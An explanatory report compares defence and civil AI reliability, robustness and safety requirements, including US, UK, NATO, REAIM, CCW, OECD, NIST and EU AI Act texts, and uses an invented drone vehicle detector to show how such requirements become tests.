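# Reliability and safety requirements for defence and civil AI: what the documents ask for and how it is tested

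## Basic terms and the stages of testing

Reliability and safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are conditions that governments, military alliances and standards bodies place on AI systems before and during use. Many of these requirements begin in a principle document, in which a government, alliance or international body states what qualities AI systems must have. These documents repeatedly use the words reliable, robust, safe, secure and effective. Engineers applied these words to aircraft, pumps and ordinary software long before AI, and they had methods for checking each quality. Those methods are harder to apply to AI because of the way developers now build most AI systems.

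### How a machine-learning model gets its behaviour

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a tax program applies the wrong rate, someone can find the line responsible. Engineers traditionally trace each system requirement down to a statement of what the software should do, then to one of how it will do it, then to the code and its checks, and back up. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive on AI for British defence, briefly describes this practice and how machine learning breaks it.

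Suppose the task is to find vehicles in pictures taken from a drone. Nobody can write a rule, based on the brightness of single pixels, that describes how a lorry looks from above in every light and half under a tree. So developers collect thousands of pictures, and people mark the vehicles in each one. The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image model may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

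During training, a computer repeatedly puts pictures through the formula, compares the output with the human marks, scores the error by a measure the developers chose, and shifts the parameters slightly to lower the error. When the score stops improving, the developers fix the parameters and try the model on pictures they kept out of training, typically 10 to 30 percent of the collection. Another kind of training is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward. Test methods are most mature for models that learn from labelled examples. The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing military AI in realistic use, leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

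The finished detector contains no rule about lorries that a reviewer could read and approve. Reviewers often cannot trace a requirement from what the system must do to how the code does it, because the method is now in the model's parameters. Training also involves chance, so the same pictures can produce different models on different runs. A test result therefore applies only to the trained version that was tested, and may not hold after retraining.

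That leaves testing as the main source of evidence, and testers of AI rely on it more than their predecessors did. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be impossible to explain a single decision in human terms, but argues that testers can still establish the overall level of risk and judge from it whether a system is fit to use. This is sound for average performance. The US Department of Defense is more cautious in its guidebook. Test pilots can fly an aircraft at a limited number of heights and speeds and assume that it behaves similarly in between, because physics supports the assumption and also shows where it fails, for instance near the speed of sound. No such theory exists for most machine-learning models, so each test provides less evidence about untested conditions. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and nobody can predict where. The guidebook concludes that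 comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that testers must search for the worst case separately from measuring the average.

None of this applies to older AI programs whose rules people wrote by hand. For a tester those are just software.

### Five qualities and one drone

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, within acceptable limits, under the conditions its designers intended. In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone carries a vehicle detector trained on summer pictures of open farmland. On flight after flight in July, it marks about 95 of every 100 vehicles. In January, with snow on the fields, it marks 60 and wrongly marks some haystacks as vehicles, so it is reliable in the conditions it was designed for but not robust to a change in them.

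Robustness is how well a system keeps performing, or fails safely, when inputs or conditions differ from those its designers intended. Because failing safely counts, a detector that found nothing in snow would still have some claim to robustness if it registered the snow, stopped and warned the operator.

The developers now add pictures of snow, dusk and haze, and the new version marks about 90 vehicles in 100 in all three conditions. The analysts on the ground still miss the convoys, because the software draws a box on a picture but gives no map position. An analyst needs four minutes to work one out, and by then the convoy has moved. The detector is robust but not effective, because effectiveness is whether users accomplish their task or mission with the system. Measuring the model alone cannot establish this.

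With automatic map positions, the analysts report convoys in time to satisfy their commander, so the system is effective. It is not safe, because the detector also marks one ambulance in fifty as a troop lorry, and an artillery unit fires on the list without checking it. Safety is freedom from unacceptable levels of harm, a definition close to the one in British defence standards, and somebody has to decide what level is unacceptable. Safety also depends on how a system is used. The same mistake would hurt nobody if an army used the detector to count traffic for road repairs.

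Security is a system's resistance to deliberate, unauthorised interference and the protection of its data. An opponent might cover lorries with patterned panels that a human would notice at once but that cause the detector to miss the lorries, or secretly add doctored images to the training data (data poisoning). Unlike snow, which tests robustness, an opponent searches for the system's weak spots, so a good average score is poor evidence of security.

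Official usage is less consistent. Some technical communities use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean acceptable worst-case performance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, quotes an international standard that defines reliability as performing "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". This definition suits equipment that wears out, such as a pump. Because software does not wear out, testers of a model more often count the share of inputs it handles correctly.

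### Distribution shift

The January failure is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error on the training pictures, including patterns that hold only there. If every lorry in the collection stood on green or brown ground, the detector may be responding largely to a dark shape on that ground. Its developers may not know this, since a model can use features that a person would ignore.

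The US Department of Defense mentions causes other than weather, such as a dirty camera lens or a new lightweight piece of hardware. Another cause is buying a civil product for military use. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to identify how military conditions differ from those a civil robot was built for, and to test how far performance drops.

The usual test can miss this problem. If developers take the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, both sets lack snow, and the score looks excellent even though the system was never tested on snow. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance after it enters use.

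### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it meets the user's actual need. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes them in engineers' traditional terms, as whether "we build it right" and whether we built "the right thing".

A system can pass verification but fail validation, as a hypothetical case in the US Department of Defense guidebook shows. A chemical-agent detector regularly samples the air. The contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, so the developers choose a training measure that penalises missed attacks heavily. False alarms increase, possibly so much that no unit can use the device on a mission. If the written requirement gives only a detection rate, the detector passes verification but fails validation because the requirement sets no limit on false alarms.

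Machine-learning developers also use "validation" in a different sense. Their validation dataset is the set of examples they use to tune a model during training. A supplier who reports that a model was "validated on 20,000 images" may mean only that the images were used for tuning, so a buyer should ask which sense is meant.

### The stages of testing

Testing starts with the data, before there is a model. Testers check whether the labels are right, whether the examples cover the intended conditions and whether anyone has tampered with them. Once training ends, the developers measure the model on their own test dataset. Testers then repeat the measurement on an independent test dataset, which the developers have never seen. A computer can run thousands of examples in minutes, but these tests cover only the model in isolation.

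Engineers then test the integrated system. They typically connect the model to a simulation of the rest of the drone, then to a mix of simulation and real hardware, then to a prototype, and finally to hardware close to the production version. These tests reveal faults that no dataset could. Engineers may need to compress the model to fit the drone's small computer, which can change the model's outputs. The real camera may deliver pictures late, or two components that work well separately may interfere with each other.

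Developmental testing is testing during design, usually by or with the developer, to find faults and check specifications. In US practice it covers tests on data, integration tests and tests of the complete system, so the stages overlap. They also repeat, because if testers trace a fault to the model, the team may have to collect data and train again, then rerun the later tests while others on the programme want to move on.

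In operational testing, testers independent of the developer test the complete system with typical users in realistic conditions. For the American armed forces, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Equipment is suitable, roughly, if a force can run, supply and maintain it in practice. Typical users matter because engineers and hand-picked crews know the system's quirks and work around them.

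The same statute protects the independence of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. The Director can report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, because people who have spent years getting a programme to work are badly placed to report that it doesn't. Civil projects go through much the same stages, often with a pilot or field trial instead of an operational test.

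Monitoring begins when the system enters service. The UK Ministry of Defence requires monitoring of both the system's performance and its environment, to confirm that the system is still working in the conditions it is approved for (its operational design domain). The drone's operators would want to know both that snow has fallen and that detections have dropped. If the developers retrain the model, testers have to check the old abilities as well as the new one, because a model retrained on snow may perform worse over summer fields. For this reason, the US Department of Defense advises programmes to keep the test teams and equipment that they would normally give up once a system is in the field.

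### From principle to test plan

The word "reliable" in a principle document gives a tester nothing to measure. It acquires content through a series of more specific texts.

| Level | Who writes it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Ministers, heads of department, alliances, international bodies | The US defence AI principles of 2020 | Usually a political or policy commitment |
| Law | Legislatures | Title 10 of the U.S. Code | Binds the department |
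| Directive | A ministry or department | The AI directive of the UK Ministry of Defence | Binds the department's own staff |
| Manual | A department's test office | The operational test manual of the US Department of Defense | Binds programme managers and testers |
| Technical standard | Defence ministries, national and international standards bodies | The British defence standard on system safety | Binds where a law, directive or contract calls for it |
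| Test plan | The programme and its testers | The operational test plan for one drone | Binds those running the test, once approved |

The table is ordered from general to specific, not by legal force. A statute outranks the principles listed above it and can be quite concrete. For example, DOT&E's *Legislation*, the list of statutes on the test office's website, includes one that requires survivability and lethality testing of major systems before full-scale production. Guidebooks and frameworks are outside this order. The American guidebook on developmental testing offers advice, and the NIST framework is voluntary.

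In the British directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks recommended good practice. However, current projects may not meet every "must". The cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet, and tells teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

A department's directive binds its own staff, but it applies to the company that trains the model mainly through the contract. If the contract doesn't give the government the right to see the training data, testers may be unable to check what the model learned from, even if the principles require it.

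## What defence and civil principle documents require

Defence principle documents usually cover reliability in a single clause, and the clauses look alike because their drafters worked from earlier ones. A typical clause names the qualities to test for, such as safety and security, limits the conditions the tests must cover, and sets the testing period, which is nearly always the system's whole life. Small differences in wording can change a tester's job considerably. The United States, for example, replaced "robustness" in a 2019 proposal with "effectiveness" in the text it adopted in 2020.

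### From "robustness" to "effectiveness"

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, proposed five principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its supporting document, *AI Principles* (2019), gives the wording and the reasoning. Under "reliable", the Board wanted every system to have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use", and wanted the Department of Defense to test and assure the system's "safety, security, and robustness" within that domain across its entire life cycle.

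Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles, with changes, in February 2020. The reliable principle in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls for testing the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of AI capabilities within "defined uses across their entire life-cycles". The announcement does not explain why "effectiveness" replaced "robustness".

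Two smaller differences are that "should" became "will", which turned advice into a commitment, and "domain of use" became "uses". The second change may matter more than it seems. A domain of use is close to an operational design domain, so it can include the season, the terrain and the type of camera, while a use can be just a purpose, such as finding vehicles in drone pictures. A programme could define that purpose explicitly and well without deciding whether there may be snow on the ground.

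The drafters may have chosen effectiveness because Title 10 already requires American testers to judge it, so they had the staff, test ranges and routines to do so. The drafters may also have considered that a robust system can be useless if its reports arrive too late.

Later documents used both versions. NATO's 2021 AI strategy kept the Board's "safety, security, and robustness" and applied it within "explicit, well-defined use cases". The 2023 *Political Declaration*, which the United States drafted for other governments to endorse, uses "safety, security, and effectiveness". A NATO member that endorsed the Declaration has therefore accepted both lists.

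In 2021, NATO also added its own clause that testing should include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". NATO kept the principles in its revised 2024 strategy but wrote that it still had to develop baseline recommendations for testing and certifying AI, so the procedures cited in 2021 were at best incomplete for AI.

### Does the American wording miss unexpected conditions?

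The case against the 2020 text is that it dropped "robustness", the only word in the clause that pointed towards conditions nobody had thought to define. Many failures come from such conditions, but the clause commits the department to testing within defined uses. A programme can therefore satisfy the principle by testing a vehicle detector over farmland in July and finding it effective, even if nobody has tested it in snow.

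The step about robustness is the weak one. The Board's sentence also confined testing to the "domain of use", so the 2019 text would not have required testing the detector over snow either. In the supporting document, the Board described reliable systems as acting "appropriately, safely, and robustly" within their domain, and it wanted tests to confirm that anomalous inputs do not drastically change a system's behaviour. For the drone, that means testing with a smudged lens or an odd shadow on a summer flight.

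The Board addressed snow under a separate principle, "governable", where it wrote that AI systems need to detect when they leave their intended domain and then either ask a human operator for guidance or halt. In a footnote, it said this was important only for high-risk purposes in less mature fields.

The adopted principles also include a governable clause, in which the department promises to design and engineer systems that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and can be disengaged or deactivated if they misbehave. The promise to test is in the reliable principle and covers only defined uses. The principles therefore require the department to build an off switch, but do not require anyone to check that it works outside those uses. The Board's draft had the same gap.

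The new wording therefore removed only an explicit duty to test unusual variations within the intended conditions, which is less than critics might suppose. Effectiveness arguably covers these variations too, since a detector that fails whenever its lens is smudged will not help its users, but this holds only if the trial includes smudged lenses. A hundred flights with a clean lens would produce a good average without showing how the detector performs with a dirty one.

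The testing that the 2020 text requires depends on how broadly a programme defines the system's use. If the use is finding vehicles on European farmland all year, the text requires a winter test. If the use is limited to summer, neither the test nor the permission to fly covers snow. A narrow definition is honest as long as commanders keep to it. But a programme under pressure can narrow the definition until the system passes, because the principles contain no rule about how broad a use must be.

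### The directive on autonomous weapons

For weapons, the department has gone much further than its principles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, reproduces the five principles and adds requirements of its own. Under paragraph 1.2.a, verification, validation and realistic testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will do the following:

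- function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures";
- complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else break it off or ask the operator before continuing;
- be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

An adversary who adapts will create conditions that the designers did not list, so testing only the listed conditions cannot meet the requirement on adversaries. The directive also defines failure broadly, with causes that include jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If a weapon engages the wrong target because a snowdrift looked like a lorry, the directive counts that as a failure even if the test plan did not include snow. Section 3 also requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour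 and to check that the AI is robust.

The directive is a persuasive answer to the charge that the department gave up on robustness for weapons, but not for much else. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and every autonomous system that is not a weapon system. An unarmed reconnaissance drone with a vehicle detector falls outside it, even if an artillery unit fires on the vehicles the detector lists. The 2020 principles, with their narrower wording, still apply to that drone, and a tester who wants more than they require has to look in the department's test manuals.

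Even for weapons, the robustness requirement is imprecise. Section 3 of the directive requires AI that is "robust according to design requirements", so whoever writes those requirements decides what counts as robust. If they don't mention snow, a weapon can qualify without being tested in it. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This qualification is sensible, because the lowest-risk weapon would be one that never fired, but the directive does not state what level is acceptable.

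The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, leaves it to officials to develop measurable requirements. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and works with the department's chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the AI principles into effect. Nearly three years after Esper adopted those principles, the department still had to turn them into something testers could measure.

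Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the testing was realistic and matched the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the testing duties in paragraph 1.2.a still apply.

### The British directive

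JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, states in paragraph 49 the principle that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". It explains the three adjectives and attaches duties to them in paragraphs 72 to 82, which makes it the most detailed of the defence texts on reliability.

In the British usage, "reliable" means that behaviour "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria". The ministry does not expect outputs to be entirely predictable, or AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain. It also accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour inside that domain. Teams must therefore define the operating context and explain it to operators and risk owners. They must also constrain the system, for instance by area, time or function, to better estimate the remaining risk.

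Robustness is a system's ability "to handle inputs outside of its intended design and respond appropriately". The ministry acknowledges that a team is unlikely to identify every such input, so paragraph 78 limits the duty to "reasonably expected inputs". Teams must define the appropriate response to those inputs and demonstrate it. For example, snow is easy to foresee in northern Europe, so the vehicle detector's team would have to decide how the detector should respond to snow and show that it does so, even if snow lay outside the domain.

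This clause is the clearest requirement in this comparison to test a system outside its design domain, and it applies to both office software and weapons. Its weakness is the word "reasonably", because a supplier and an independent tester can disagree about what a team should have expected, and the directive does not settle such disagreements.

Teams must analyse security threats to the whole chain, including the development environment, suppliers and data. They must report any vulnerabilities they cannot remove to the person who owns the risk. They must also consider how a failure in one system could spread to connected systems.

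The ministry gives no performance figure. Under paragraph 76, teams must set clear targets for the operating context and demonstrate them to a level of confidence that fits the risk of failure. Where AI replaces or supports an existing method, teams have to consider whether the targets for that method are still acceptable. If they are, the ministry suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". For example, if human analysts now find 85 vehicles in 100, the detector's team can start from that figure. However, an overall comparison can hide a loss, because a detector that beats the analysts in summer and does much worse in winter may still match them over the year.

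### Two meanings of robustness

The British definition of robustness concerns the response to a strange input, but engineers commonly define it by performance. Specialists from ministries, arms companies and universities wrote the European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which they offered as "food for thought". Its annex defines robustness as the ability of systems to maintain their level of performance, as their developers intended, "under any circumstances". The wording comes from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms.

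A system can respond safely without performing steadily, and vice versa. For example, three hypothetical versions of the vehicle detector are all designed for summer farmland, where each finds 95 out of 100 vehicles.

The original version finds 60 in 100 vehicles over snow and gives no warning, so it is not robust in either sense. The second version recognises snow in 97 of 100 pictures, marks no vehicles in them and alerts the operator. It does very well by the British definition but fails by the European one, because its performance drops almost to nothing. The third version finds 92 in 100 vehicles over snow, close to its summer figure, but over the sea it marks wave crests as lorries with high confidence. It performs steadily in snow but has no safe response to a scene it was not built for.

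To test for a safe response, someone first has to specify the right response, such as a warning within two seconds. Testers then collect inputs the system wasn't designed to handle and count how often it responds as specified. They also need ordinary inputs, since a detector that raised the alarm at every picture would score perfectly on the unusual ones. The unusual pictures need little preparation, because testers only have to know that the system wasn't designed for them and don't have to mark the vehicles in them.

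Testing for steady performance takes more work. Testers apply the same measure, here the share of vehicles found, in each condition and compare the result with the figure for normal conditions. They need labelled images for snow, dusk, haze and every other condition on the list, and a limit on the acceptable drop. The annex suggests measuring delays, errors and deviations while introducing faults and simulating attacks. Nobody can test "any circumstances", and no detector would keep its performance with mud over the whole lens, so a buyer who copies the definition into a contract has to replace those words with a list of conditions.

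Reliability can mean performing steadily across a wide range of conditions or stopping safely when a system cannot work as intended. Which meaning is more useful depends on whether the mission can tolerate an interruption. If a reconnaissance drone marks nothing and warns its operator, the army loses one flight. A system that intercepts incoming rockets cannot safely stop during an attack, so its users need steady performance. Paragraph 1.2.a of the American weapons directive covers both meanings by requiring weapons to work against countermeasures and to break off engagements they cannot complete as intended.

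The documents also differ on where reliability ends and robustness begins. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training aid produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, counts performance in "both normal and degraded conditions" as reliability. It keeps robustness for stress tests with extreme inputs, hostile pressure and fail-safe mechanisms. The European annex's five measures of reliability include performance on slightly altered data, the ability to recognise data unlike the training data, and resistance to hostile inputs. The British directive would count the last two as robustness or security. A supplier's claim of "tested reliability" may therefore cover such tests or omit them, depending on whose definitions the supplier uses.

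### International texts on military AI

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) follows the US principles closely. States should give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and subject its safety, security and effectiveness to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses. For systems that keep learning after deployment, states should also use monitoring or similar means to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Robustness does not appear in the text. A separate measure calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the declaration is not legally binding, and 32 states had endorsed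 it by 1 November 2023.

In February 2026, governments agreed a newer document, *Pathways to Action*, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. It calls for "robust testing, evaluation, validation and verification" (REAIM, 2026), so "robust" now describes the testing instead of the system. The document mentions the robustness of AI itself only as a subject for research. Where suitable, testing should lead to certification against requirements that are proportionate to benefits and risks.

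The most useful phrase for a tester in the REAIM document would link systems to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". The American principles require testing within a given use, whereas REAIM ties the permitted use to the tests already carried out, which gives a programme less room to claim more than its evidence supports. REAIM also asks states to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" in their risk assessments, and to update these assessments as systems, environments and threats change. It warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for assuring them.

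Its political weight is modest. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) counts 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending, while HCSS's later *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) gives more than 40. Either way, fewer countries supported it than supported the documents of the first two summits, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out. The United States, whose wording had shaped many of the earlier clauses, did not sign.

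A group of governmental experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has been drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that could become legally binding, but progress has been slow. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states ensure that those responsible understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations "in their expected use", and its anticipated effects "in different circumstances". One way to do this is through testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".

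Unlike the other texts, the draft sets a standard for how well a weapon is understood. A state could comply with this provision by testing a weapon thoroughly, learning that it is unreliable in rain, and telling its commanders so. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes complaints from some delegates that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, asked for those concepts to be restored and urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations". Caution is warranted because a simulation contains only the conditions its builders thought to include.

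States at the November 2026 conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference produced no binding rules. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any single country can block a stricter clause.

### Civil documents

The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a civil body, set the broadest conditions of any of these texts. They date from 2019, and governments revised them in 2024, but they are not legally binding. They state that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their life cycle, so that they function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in "other adverse conditions". The United States approved the principles nine months before Esper adopted the narrower military text, whose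 phrase "within those defined uses" can leave out misuse and adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added a provision on overriding, repairing or safely retiring systems that risk causing undue harm.

NIST's voluntary 2023 framework covers both meanings of robustness. It uses a standard definition about maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", which a tester can at least try to test, whereas testing under "any" circumstances would be impossible. It also says that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise potential harm. Under the framework, organisations should document how far their results generalise beyond the conditions of development.

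The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its reliability requirement is weak. Each party must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, and these could include quality and security requirements. A party could comply without requiring any tests. The treaty does not cover national defence.

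The European Union has gone furthest in law. Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. The first of these duties take effect in December 2027. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with it. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness.

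Article 15 is more specific about attacks, requiring technical measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Developers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs and reinforce the bias.

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* observes that the EU AI Act does not clearly define these three qualities or explain what level of each is appropriate. The Act's main practical requirement is that the instructions for use declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. Buyers can therefore check the declared figures, although the provider chooses them. The Act also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

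The Act does not apply to systems that their makers or users intend exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on purpose, so the same model can be exempt in an army drone but subject to Article 15 in a police drone, if the police use counts as high-risk.

### The clauses compared

None of these texts contains a performance figure. That is reasonable because they cover everything from payroll software to missile defence, and a detection rate of 95 percent could be more than enough for one task and disastrous for another. The more useful documents assign somebody to choose the figure: the project team in Britain, the provider under the EU Act, and senior officials for American weapons.

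| Document | What it requires | In which conditions | Over what period | Legal force | Any number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board proposal, 2019 | Tested safety, security, robustness | Defined domain of use | Entire life cycle | Advice | No |
| U.S. Department of Defense principles, 2020 | Tested safety, security, effectiveness | Defined uses | Entire life cycle | Department policy | No |
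| NATO principles, 2021 | Tested safety, security, robustness | Defined use cases | Entire life cycle | Political commitment | No |
| U.S. Department of Defense weapons directive, 2023 | Weapons that function as anticipated and are robust enough to minimise failures | Realistic operations against adaptive adversaries | Development, fielding and later changes | Binds the department | No; officials to oversee thresholds |
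| *Political Declaration*, 2023 | Tested safety, security, effectiveness | Well-defined uses | Entire life cycle | Not binding | No |
| UK Ministry of Defence directive, 2024 | Demonstrated reliability, robustness, security | Design domain, plus reasonably expected inputs outside it | Whole life cycle | Binds the ministry's staff | No; teams set targets |
| CCW GGE on LAWS draft, 2025 | Understanding of capabilities, limits and effects | Expected use; different circumstances for effects | Not stated in the testing clause | None; a draft | No |
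| REAIM text, 2026 | Robust testing, with certification where appropriate | Defined use cases | Risk assessments updated regularly | Not binding | No |
| OECD Principles, revised 2024 | Robust, secure and safe systems | Normal use, foreseeable misuse, adverse conditions | Entire life cycle | Not binding | No |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Valid, reliable, safe, secure and resilient systems | Expected and unexpected settings | Life cycle | Voluntary | No |
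| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Measures to promote reliability | Not specified | Life cycle | Binds states that ratify | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The operating environment, including attacks | Life cycle | Binding law for high-risk systems; purely military systems excluded | No; provider declares accuracy |

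## Writing a requirement that can be tested

The principle that AI must be reliable becomes a testable requirement once its author specifies where the system has to work, what testers will count and what result is good enough. Suppose, for example, that an army wants the drone's vehicle detector to search pictures of a border region so that analysts can report convoys. All figures for the detector are invented.

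### The domain of use

The term operational design domain comes from automated driving. A car that drives itself well on a dry motorway may fail on a snowy lane, so its maker has to state the conditions in which the automation works. SAE International, an association of engineers, defined the domain as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary, repeats that definition and gives examples such as geography, time of day and type of road. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) adds a common hierarchy of conditions and a format for writing them down. According to ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, companies need such formats to compare and reuse each other's domains. A defence buyer has the same need, because it cannot compare one supplier's "all-weather" with another's "visibility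 above 5 km".

A domain describes one system, and it changes when the makers fit a new sensor. The sensor does not change the conditions in the region where the army wants to fly, such as snow from December to March.

SAE's wording covers the conditions the developers designed for. Paragraph 177 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 also requires teams to define the approved domain, the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably. If the developers designed the detector for April to October but the testers flew only in July, the approved domain covers only July.

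A first draft of the detector's domain might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside it | How the crew can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Visibility above 5 km, no rain, no snow on the ground | Fog, rain, snow cover | Forecast and camera picture |
| Light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Dusk and night | Clock |
| Terrain | Farmland and villages | Forest, cities, open water | Map |
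| Altitude | 300 to 600 metres above the ground | Lower or higher | Altimeter |
| Sensor | One named camera with a clean lens | Other cameras, a dirty lens | Inspection before take-off |
| Target types | Cars, lorries, armoured vehicles, ambulances | Motorcycles, trailers | No check possible |
| Enemy concealment | Nets over up to half of the vehicle | Full netting, patterned panels, decoys | No check possible |

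The last column matters because a commander can keep the drone within its limits only if somebody can check them. A commander can cancel a flight when it snows but cannot stop the enemy from using nets. If the drafters put full netting outside the domain, the test score will exclude netted lorries even though the drone will still encounter them on the battlefield. Under paragraph 209 of JSP 936, assurance has to cover situations in which a system can reasonably be expected to leave its domain, and the ministry gives enemy action as a likely cause. The requirement should therefore include a separate figure for netted vehicles, even if it is a poor one. Commanders would then know how often the drone misses netted vehicles, and so how little they can conclude when it detects nothing.

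A list of limits also omits how common each condition is. Under paragraph 145, the written requirements must cover the data distributions for training and testing. The test distribution affects the overall score. Suppose the detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles on farmland and 75 of 100 in villages. If nine-tenths of the test vehicles are on farmland, the overall score is 93%. If half are in villages, it is 85%, so a supplier who chooses the mix can raise the score by eight percentage points without improving the detector.

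### Purpose and misuse

The EU AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material count as evidence of that purpose. A provider who advertises a detector for "day and night" therefore cannot easily rely on a manual that limits it to daylight.

An operational design domain is usually more exact about physical conditions, but it can leave out who is using the system and why. A police force could use the detector to follow protesters' cars and stay within every row of the table. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that is likely given how people ordinarily behave. An obvious example is an artillery unit that fires on the basis of the detector's list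 without checking it. A military drafter can borrow the ideas of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse by adding a row for the permitted use, here reporting convoys to an analyst, and another for the misuse the team expects.

### Domains too narrow or too wide

A narrow domain makes a test easy to pass, and the best protection is to require that the domain cover a minimum share of real missions. Suppose the brigade logged 200 drone missions last year, and 24 met every condition in the table. The detector would have been available for 12 percent of them. The army can require the domain to cover, say, 60 percent of logged missions, which would force the developers to deal with rain or dusk. The log is an imperfect guide, since the next operation may be somewhere else, but using it is better than letting the supplier choose the domain.

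A domain can also be too wide. If the requirement covers all weathers and every continent, the testers need labelled pictures from a huge number of combinations of conditions. Testers have traditionally checked that a requirement is testable, and for AI the US Department of Defense also wants them to consider whether the testing is feasible and affordable. A team that cannot afford to test a wide domain will probably sample it thinly and report an average, which could hide a complete failure in one type of terrain.

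It is sensible to approve a system for a limited set of conditions first, then add others once there is evidence for each. This works well for a detector but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because users can ask it for almost anything.

### What to count

Suppose software cuts the pictures from each flight into square tiles, and the detector either alerts on a tile or stays silent. Four measures describe how well it does this:

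- Sensitivity is the share of tiles with vehicles on which the detector alerts. Engineers also call it recall or probability of detection.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of tiles without vehicles on which it alerts.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.
- Calibration is how closely the detector's confidence scores match the frequency with which it is right.

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. One flight produces 10,000 tiles, of which 100 contain vehicles.

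| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles with vehicles | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Tiles without vehicles | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
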